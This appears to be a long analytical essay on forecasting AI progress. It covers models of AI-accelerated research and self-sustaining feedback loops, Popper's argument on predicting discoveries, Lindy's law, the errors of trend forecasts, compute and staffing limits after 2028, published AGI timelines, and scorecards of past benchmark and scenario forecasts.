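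| Research speed-up from each doubling (s) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | Fades |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Holds steady |
| 1.8 | 12 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 | Accelerates |

AI speeds up research in all three rows. Growth still fades in the top row, because difficulty rises faster than speed.

In the bottom row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 72 months. Efficiency would then be infinite, which is impossible. The example leaves out the time needed to train a new model and put it to work. If that adds three months to every doubling, growth speeds up until efficiency doubles about every three months, then stays at that exponential rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this delay as a neglected factor. It finds that growth towards infinity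 on a particular date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity on any date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another possible limit, which is that only part of a gain in capability may survive the development process and lead to better research.

The table also leaves out growth in staff and chips. Suppose these research inputs grow by 50% a year. Without help from AI, that growth would exactly offset the rising difficulty, and efficiency would double every 12 months. With help at the level of the top row, efficiency would eventually double every 6.6 months, about 1.8 times as fast. So AI can nearly double the pace of progress even when the feedback loop would fade if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

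The general formula is:

long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − L), where L = ln s / ln d

Here d is the factor by which each doubling makes the next one harder (1.5 in the example), and L is the strength of the loop. L is 0 if AI gives no help and 1 if the loop can sustain exponential growth with constant staff and chips. The formula applies only when L is below 1. Above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

### How strong the loop is now

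Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI research was to a self-sustaining acceleration. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than machines' ability to find them.

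In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three quantities. The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithms have improved compared with the growth in research effort. The second is how much improvements in AI add to that effort, and the third is how much gains in algorithmic efficiency improve the AI. Because the quantities multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop. In most industries that economists have studied, the feedback from existing technology to new discoveries is far too weak to sustain itself, so steady progress has required ever more researchers.

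Using the available data, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, which is about 60% of the required gain. They also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

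Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the threshold is much further away, arguing that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, this would mean each ECI point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. A ten-point gain would then make research 1.2 to 1.3 times as productive, compared with 2.4 times at 9% a point. Naam's chart of the loop draws on a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong, so they probably disagree more about the model's inputs than its theory.

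Those numbers are the weak point of both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues based their 9% on the speed-ups AI engineers report, which is the kind of evidence METR distrusted at Anthropic. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is closer to Naam's. Naam published before METR's report and concluded from public evidence that runaway acceleration was not happening.

METR's figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to a loop at about 40% of the threshold. That is stronger than Naam's estimate of 10% to 20%, which would give a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25. It is weaker than a loop at 60%, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as staff and chips alone would. The comparison is loose because the formula describes a pace that takes years to settle, while METR measured one year at one company. If METR is roughly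 right, Naam's estimate looks too low for Anthropic, but his conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself still holds.

In another feedback loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration partly because it works more slowly. A company can start using a better coding model as soon as it finishes testing it, but it may wait years for a data centre.

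### Growth spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends on its own.

If training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. The same limit applies to the output of an engineer who spends half the day coding, if AI speeds up only the coding. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If chip-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two.

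A growth spurt like this is itself an S-curve, produced by AI's own research. Its steep part would look the same on a chart as the start of a lasting acceleration, and METR's 12 months of faster gains are too short to distinguish the two. METR looked for limits that would end such a spurt and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this finding.

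The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at the skills that improve algorithms, which are mostly easy to check, but improve more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the narrow skills are enough to keep the loop going. Anthropic's index could then keep rising at twice its old rate while lawyers and nurses noticed little change in what AI could do for them.

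### Steeper curves or earlier successors

How much AI's help raises the average rate of progress depends on what it speeds up. In the earlier example, methods that each bring a tenfold gain arrive every two years. Suppose AI helps developers get each method's gains in one year instead of three but doesn't make the next method arrive sooner. Progress becomes more uneven, but the average doubling time is still 7.2 months. If AI instead halves the wait for each new method, the average falls to 3.6 months.

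AI may also raise a method's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tested changes to training recipes, and some of them had this effect. Such changes add to total progress, so AI's help with an old method can do more than make it plateau sooner.

Current AI is probably better at speeding up progress on an existing S-curve than at starting a new one. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, than in the design of new architectures, which take far more to test. An AI system can write the code for a hundred new designs in an afternoon, but training them still requires chips. Developers already use a lot of computing for such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Models also chose research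 ideas poorly in Redwood Research's trials, which is further evidence that they are worse at starting new curves.

But researchers don't always need good taste to find a method. They have often had to try many variations before one worked, so an assistant that makes each small trial ten times cheaper could lead to the discovery sooner even if it never proposed the winning idea. This would help most with methods that already show promise in small models, as several of the continual-learning prototypes do. It would help less with a method like reasoning training, which provided little benefit until base models were good enough.

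If AI mostly steepens existing curves, it also shortens the period over which anyone can forecast from them. A forecaster might correctly estimate that present methods have three years of improvement left at the old pace. At twice that pace, the same improvement would take 18 months, and the rest of the three-year forecast would depend on a method the forecaster may not know about. The forecast would be more reliable where gains depend on new data centres, because faster coding by AI does not speed up construction.

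## Why do forecasts weaken beyond a few years?

A forecast for 2027 can be based on data centres and methods already in development. By the mid-2030s, progress will depend partly on ideas nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict such ideas scientifically, and that this makes the future of society unpredictable.

### Predicting discoveries

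Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out Popper's argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, and therefore nobody can predict the course of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him on the second step: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He reasoned that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it.

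Popper was criticizing Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of history, but his argument applies equally to AI. Anyone who could have fully described reasoning training in 2015 would have invented the method by doing so.

He also warned against treating a trend as a law. A scientific law supports conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", whereas a trend is a pattern in what has happened so far and may reverse when its causes change. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but AI research is not isolated and does not repeat itself in this way. The scaling law for pretraining supports a conditional prediction of roughly how far the loss will fall if a company uses ten times as much computing power, but it can't be used to predict whether the company will manage to buy the chips.

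Mises Wire objects that Popper defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later but don't know now, which makes it true by definition that nobody knows it now. This doesn't prove that any important discoveries remain, though the article agrees that they probably do. It also mentions the more practical objection that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the 20th century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. AI researchers can likewise say they want a model that keeps learning after its release, without knowing which design will work.

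Popper's argument also leaves open whether we can predict how often discoveries will come. An insurer can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

### A constant rate of arrival

The simplest model of this kind assumes that new methods arrive at random but at a constant average rate. A new one is equally likely in any month, however long ago the last one came. If the average gap between methods is T years, then:

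chance that none arrives in the next t years = exp(−t/T)

80,000 Hours puts the gap between new drivers of progress at one or two years, and the gap between deeper advances, such as the transformer, at about ten. If new drivers arrive two years apart on average, the chance that none arrives in the next three years, by late 2029, is exp(−1.5), or about 22%. The chance of at least one deeper advance in that time is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. A forecaster would therefore be wrong more than one time in five when counting on a new driver, and slightly more often when ruling out a deeper advance.

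The range of likely outcomes widens with time, even if a forecaster knows the exact rate at which new methods arrive. If the average time between new methods is two years, there is about a 93% chance that zero to three will arrive in three years. Over ten years, the average is five, with about an 89% chance of two to eight. If each method multiplies capability by 10, the three-year forecast ranges from no gain to a 1,000-fold gain, and the ten-year forecast ranges from a 100-fold gain to a 100-million-fold gain.

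New methods may arrive more regularly than they would at random. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers can tell when a method is starting to yield less, and then look for another. New methods could also arrive in clusters, because several may depend on the same advance, such as a better base model or cheaper computing.

The model also treats next year and 2035 alike, although we know more about next year. Earlier methods took three years or more to go from prototype to large-scale use. If that remains true, any method that will matter before late 2029 already exists in some laboratory. Forecasters can examine these prototypes, though they still have to guess which will succeed. After that date, the important methods may include some that nobody has thought of yet, so Popper's argument applies in full. The time it takes to develop a method therefore sets a rough limit on how far ahead anyone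 can forecast by examining methods.

That limit may be getting shorter. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so they could train a very large model using a new design almost at once. He also expects companies to have several proposals in reserve, which they would try within months if current scaling stopped working. This is plausible for designs that need only more chips, but not for a method like reasoning training, which had to wait for better base models.

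### How often do new methods arrive?

Forecasters have only a handful of cases, chosen with hindsight, from which to estimate how often new AI methods arrive, whereas insurers can estimate death rates from millions of deaths.

Alexander's own list of landmarks has six entries: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022, and chains of reasoning in 2024. He offers it as a sketch. It leaves out scaled pretraining and agent training, which others would count. The chance of a three-year drought depends heavily on such choices:

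| How the methods are counted | Average gap | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 year | 5% |
| One every two years | 2 years | 22% |
| Alexander's list after 2017, plus pretraining and agent training | 2.3 years | 26% |
| Alexander's list after 2017 | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Alexander's list after 2010 | 5.3 years | 57% |

(The last three rows leave out the method that opens the period, because a count that starts with a success makes the rate look too high.)

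Even if researchers agreed on a list, the rate would remain uncertain because the list would contain so few events. Three methods in 16 years, as in the last row, could easily come from a true rate several times higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for the rate puts the chance of three years without a new method anywhere between 19% and 89%. The evidence is even thinner for deep advances. Only the transformer has followed deep learning since 2010, and one event in 16 years is compatible with anything from under 1% to about a 65% chance of another within three years. The 26% figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to lend it much support.

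Some methods have also brought much larger gains than others, so a forecaster who predicted exactly how many new methods would arrive could still be badly wrong about the gains.

### Lindy's law

Alexander avoids estimating a rate by using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The law follows from the assumption that we are looking at the thing at a random moment in its life.

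Suppose a trend has lasted T years. If the present is a random moment, the share of the trend's life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years only if its whole life is at least T + t years, which means that the share already passed is at most T / (T + t). The chance of a number between 0 and 1 falling below that value is the value itself, so:

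chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half. The median remaining life is therefore the same as the present age. (Alexander writes that a process will continue about as long again "on average", but under this formula the average is infinite, because the small chances of enormously long lives never add up to a finite number.)

Astral Codex Ten's essay on sigmoids applies the law to AI scaling, which most people date from 2019. After seven years, the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting another two and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The essay on new paradigms applies the law to the wait for a breakthrough. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting at least three more for something equally important is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so after 16 years without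 an equally important advance, the chance of one within about five more years is also 25%.

Lindy's law can be derived from the constant-rate model. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then sees T years pass without an event. Averaging the constant-rate formula over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each remains, gives T / (T + t) again. Because the rate is uncertain, the law gives extreme outcomes a higher probability. If deep advances were known to arrive once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the next 50 years would be under 1%. Under Lindy's law, after nine years without one, it is 15%.

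The answer depends on when the clock starts. Alexander dates GPT-1 to 2017, but OpenAI released it in June 2018, and 2017 was the year of the transformer. The slip doesn't affect his 22%, which he counts from 2019. But other starting dates are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning wins the image contest | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 42% |
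| 2018, GPT-1 | 8 years | 20% | 38% | 56% |
| 2019, the usual date for the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

There is a good case for the last row. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and both Epoch AI and METR found that progress sped up around 2024. If we count from then, the present pace is as likely as not to change again by 2028, although the change could be another acceleration.

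The law also gives poor forecasts just after an important event. Someone who used it in 2018, one year after the transformer, would have put the chance of an equally revolutionary advance by 2021 at 75%. Alexander himself judges that none had come by 2026. One failed forecast can't refute a claim about probabilities, but there is reason to expect this failure, because people ask how long a wait or a trend will last when something has just happened, not at a random moment.

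Physicists and philosophers argued over the same formula long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed it as a general way to predict how long things last, including the human species. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, granted that Gott's proposal had "a grain of truth" but denied that it had universal predictive power. According to The New York Times, he drew up a notarised list of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department and picked the six that were over 10 years old. Gott's formula gave each of them a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 against each dog living that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, which was still a good bet for Caves given how long dogs usually live.

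Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, also found problems in the details of Gott's argument but defended its main insight, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. It is unclear whether AI progress is one of those circumstances. As with the dogs, we know something about what keeps it going. It needs chips, power, money and researchers, and people can estimate when each will run short. Alexander accepts that such estimates should come first. He recommends Lindy's law to people who refuse to make them but still insist that the trend is about to end, and it works well for that purpose.

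### The errors of trend forecasts

A forecaster can also ignore methods and extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They used yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer. For each technology, they chose past dates, estimated the rate of improvement from the five yearly changes before each date, and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

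Their model says that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and that the effects of the shocks last. A factory that finds a cheaper process this year keeps the saving next year. Under this model, the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to:

t + t²/m

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from errors in the estimated trend. If the trend slightly overestimates the yearly change, the resulting forecast error is ten times as large after ten years as after one.

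With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year, 4.8 for three and 30 for ten. These are squared errors, so the typical error is twice as large at three years as at one (the square root of 4.8/1.2), and five times as large at ten. If one-year forecasts for a technology are typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, three-year forecasts would be wrong by a factor of 1.44 and ten-year forecasts by a factor of about 2.5.

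The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size however far ahead the forecast looked. Costs that fell unusually fast in one year tended to do so in the next, so shocks built up. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, which is only approximate for such short histories, implies that the typical error is about 2.5 times as large at three years as at one year, and about 6.6 times as large at ten years.

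These results weaken the case for precise long-range forecasts, but they also count against the strongest reading of Popper. Farmer and Lafond made informative forecasts without knowing about the inventions behind each curve. Some trends broke, and the forecast errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Using solar prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond were unsure how far panel prices would fall by 2030, but they estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

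AI is probably harder to forecast than most of the technologies they studied. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Someone forecasting in real time can't know in advance which technologies will disappoint. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and measures of AI capability improve very fast. Forecasts are also more reliable with a longer history. The basic formula puts the ten-year error at about five times the one-year error when there are five past changes to work from, and about four times when there are 16. The current pace of AI progress has only about two years of history behind it.

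People who disagree slightly about the pace of AI progress can give similar forecasts for next year and incompatible ones for 2036. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months instead of every seven, after one year it will be 2.4 times as long as it would have been at the slower pace. It will be about 15 times as long after three years, and more than 7,000 times as long after ten.

Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential doesn't solve the problem. *Making AI Inevitable* describes how Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many of these curves, applied one to internet use in the early 2000s. In 2005 he expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis said at the time that the forecast was only notional. Still, he knew that internet use could not exceed 100%, which is much better information about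 the ceiling than anyone has for AI, and his plateau was about 20 points too low. In 2007 Apple introduced the iPhone, which probably brought many people online who had never wanted a computer.

### Limits after 2028

Extending a trend is also risky when we know that something it depends on will run short. 80,000 Hours expects shortages of chips, electricity, money and researchers to slow AI progress after about 2028.

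The chip limit is the most specific. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Once AI chips take up most of TSMC's advanced capacity, further growth will require new factories and more of these machines. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. Chips also become about 30% more efficient each year. Together, these would multiply the computing power available for AI by 1.2 × 1.3 each year, which is growth of a little over 50%, whereas it has recently been tripling or more.

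How much that would slow progress depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If growth in computing power then slowed to 50% a year while algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and two years of progress at the old rate would take about 2.9 years. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as growth in computing power, the same gains would take 5.4 years. 80,000 Hours gives a similar range of three to five years, or five to seven if the number of researchers also stops growing quickly.

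That last condition may matter as much as chips. *Making AI Inevitable* cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. An economy can make up for that by adding 5% or 6% more researchers a year. AI companies have been hiring much faster. OpenAI's staff doubled roughly every year, from about 300 people in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours suggests that the field might need to double its workforce every one to three years to keep up its pace, and expects growth to slow in the early 2030s as the supply of talented people runs out. Alexander, by contrast, expects growth in the number of researchers to make new paradigms arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts, though both views could be right for different decades.

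Electricity and money are more flexible. At the current rate of sales, AI chips would use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. The United States could build enough power stations, but not quickly, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers might prevent it. Training with a hundred times the computing power that 80,000 Hours expects for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars.

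None of these limits is fixed, because each depends on how much people will pay to overcome it. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years, and could spend far more if AI were earning trillions. The 20% figure for lithography is also uncertain. It rests partly on podcast remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a chip analysis firm, and 80,000 Hours presents it only as a possibility.

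AI could develop very differently in the early 2030s depending on how much revenue it brings in and how much AI research it can do itself. Computing power grows 243-fold in five years if it triples every year, but only 7.6-fold if it grows by half each year. The gap between these two paths is a factor of 4 after two years and a factor of 32 after five. A forecast halfway between them might describe a future that hardly anyone expects.

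### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive span more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an "automated coder" first and then AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, collects forecasts for two milestones of its own. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests). It published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

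| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An automated coder | About 2027–2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than experts at almost all cognitive tasks | One to three years after the automated coder |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours | AGI | More likely than not by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
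| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates come from July 2026, and 80,000 Hours is the source for those of the AI Futures Project.

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it passes a short set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its stricter question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so its forecast date also depends on progress in robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute instead requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI still fell short would delay the date.

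The institute's dates also assume that such AI arrives this century. Its median expert put the chance of that at 80%, where arrival required most of the panel to agree that it had happened. A median date of 2050 under that assumption therefore implies, very roughly, a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. These experts would consider arrival more likely than not only by a later date.

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's second milestone and the institute's definition describe fairly similar systems, but their forecast dates are about 15 to 20 years apart. A small error in the doubling time could not produce that gap by itself. The forecasters must disagree about larger questions, such as whether AI will speed up its own development before chips and researchers run short, and whether skill at coding will carry over to work that is hard to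 check.

Individual forecasters are unsure too. The 80,000 Hours article gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years and 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including decades in which AI improves but the world stays fairly normal. The article adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

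## How well have forecasts for two or three years ahead turned out?

Many short-range forecasts about AI have come due. The most useful ones name a date and a result that other people can check. Most of these look only a year ahead, so two- and three-year forecasts have been tested less often than the number of published scorecards suggests.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57%, and the result was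 68%. The forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely, so they were overconfident. They did better on the other two benchmarks, where progress was somewhat faster than they expected in understanding video and somewhat slower in recognising deliberately altered images.

The longer-range forecasts for MATH were also too low. The forecasters had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025, but the record reached 69.6% by June 2023.

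Most of the first year's error came from one result, the 50.3% record set by Google's Minerva model, which Google released on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the official score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But forecasters outside Hypermind also had low expectations. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then.

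Some people did much better after that surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle. The crowd forecast on Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. One participant had withdrawn from the MMLU question on another platform because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did.

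In 2022, a tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts about 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They had not foreseen Minerva, and the record passed 55% by June 2023. They later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt still judged the tournament's AI experts to be more accurate. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

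Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with end-of-year scores. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. However, these forecasts looked only one year ahead, and respondents could take into account that OpenAI's o3 had recently raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

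Even people who expect fast progress can be far too cautious. 80,000 Hours admits to one such miss in its article on AGI, whose writer forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The article does not state whether this meant the original problems or Tier 4, a harder set Epoch AI added in July 2025, but the forecast was much too low either way. If it meant the original problems, the 2025 survey result shows that AI had passed 32% a year early. If it meant Tier 4, the best score was about 5% at launch and 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By then Epoch AI had replaced the 50 launch problems with a corrected set of 43, so the comparison is not exact.

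### Scenarios and broad claims

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) splits the first three years of the story into 35 predictions and grades them:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
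| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Kokotajlo's forecasts became less accurate the further ahead he looked, but even in the third year he was right more often than wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists three misses. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had written a plausible story and was not confident that everything in it would happen. He therefore gave no probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether he was overconfident.

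Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a faster-moving scenario that came out in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The authors later raised that estimate to about 75%. If those rates continued, an event two years away in the scenario would take about 37 months at 65% of the pace, or 32 months at 75%. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The authors doubted that any company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research was less accurate.

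The scenario was never the median forecast of all its authors. One of them, Eli Lifland, gave a median date in the early 2030s for the full automation of coding, several years later than in the scenario. His forecast may therefore prove accurate even if the scenario does not.

By August 2025, readers had noticed that AI progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion begun by tdo (2025), one commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made about half of the predicted gain. Another commenter read one of the scenario's curves as predicting a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes, so the curve was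 nearly six times too high.

The same error looks much smaller when measured in months, because a quantity that doubles every few months takes little time to change by a large factor. Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted. 80,000 Hours puts the time horizon at two or three hours.

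In another well-known forecast from this period, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions. Of the four with a verdict, three were on track and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. Of the other four, two were open and two were too early to grade.

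Amodei's best-known short-range forecast is hard to grade. In an August 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated human, even after about an hour's conversation, could come in two or three years, which meant between August 2025 and August 2026. The closest test is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which participants spoke by text with a person and a model for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, participants judged it to be the human 73% of the time. The conversations were much shorter than an hour, and passing as human does not require much education, but the forecast looks reasonable as a claim about conversation.

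Amodei's forecast looks weaker as a claim about general ability. By 2024 models were answering science questions about as well as people with doctorates, but according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude did not finish the children's game Pokémon Red until May 2026, taking about 112,000 steps. Amodei gave a date but no measurable result, so people who disagree about what he meant can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

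Anthropic has since made a more demanding forecast, of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could fully, or almost fully, automate AI research. The deadline is still a few months away, but the forecast will probably fail on this interpretation, because METR found in October 2026 that AI still worked mainly as an assistant to researchers at Anthropic.

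### Work inside AI companies

Forecasters have usually had to infer how well AI does real work from benchmarks, because companies did not publish suitable data. OpenAI began publishing such data in September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met a target, set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was a company target rather than an independent forecast, and OpenAI chose both the definition and the measurements.

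OpenAI's November update, published under the same main title, gives a better idea of how reliable the agents were. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

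In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that influential forecasts are badly wrong about real work. He finds that AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes 80% of the time inside Google, and tasks of 16 minutes at the same rate inside OpenAI. For the OpenAI figure, he first raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

Naam compares these figures with an estimate based on benchmarks. In METR's data, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on the ECI, so a model's ECI score can be used to estimate its horizon in place of a METR test. This method gives horizons of roughly six to nine hours, 33 times as long as the one Naam found at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon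 grew much more slowly from June to October than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It times skilled people who have never seen the project before, while a company's own experts might need as little as a tenth of the time. Naam acknowledges this and points out that even a tenfold correction would not close the gap. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four.

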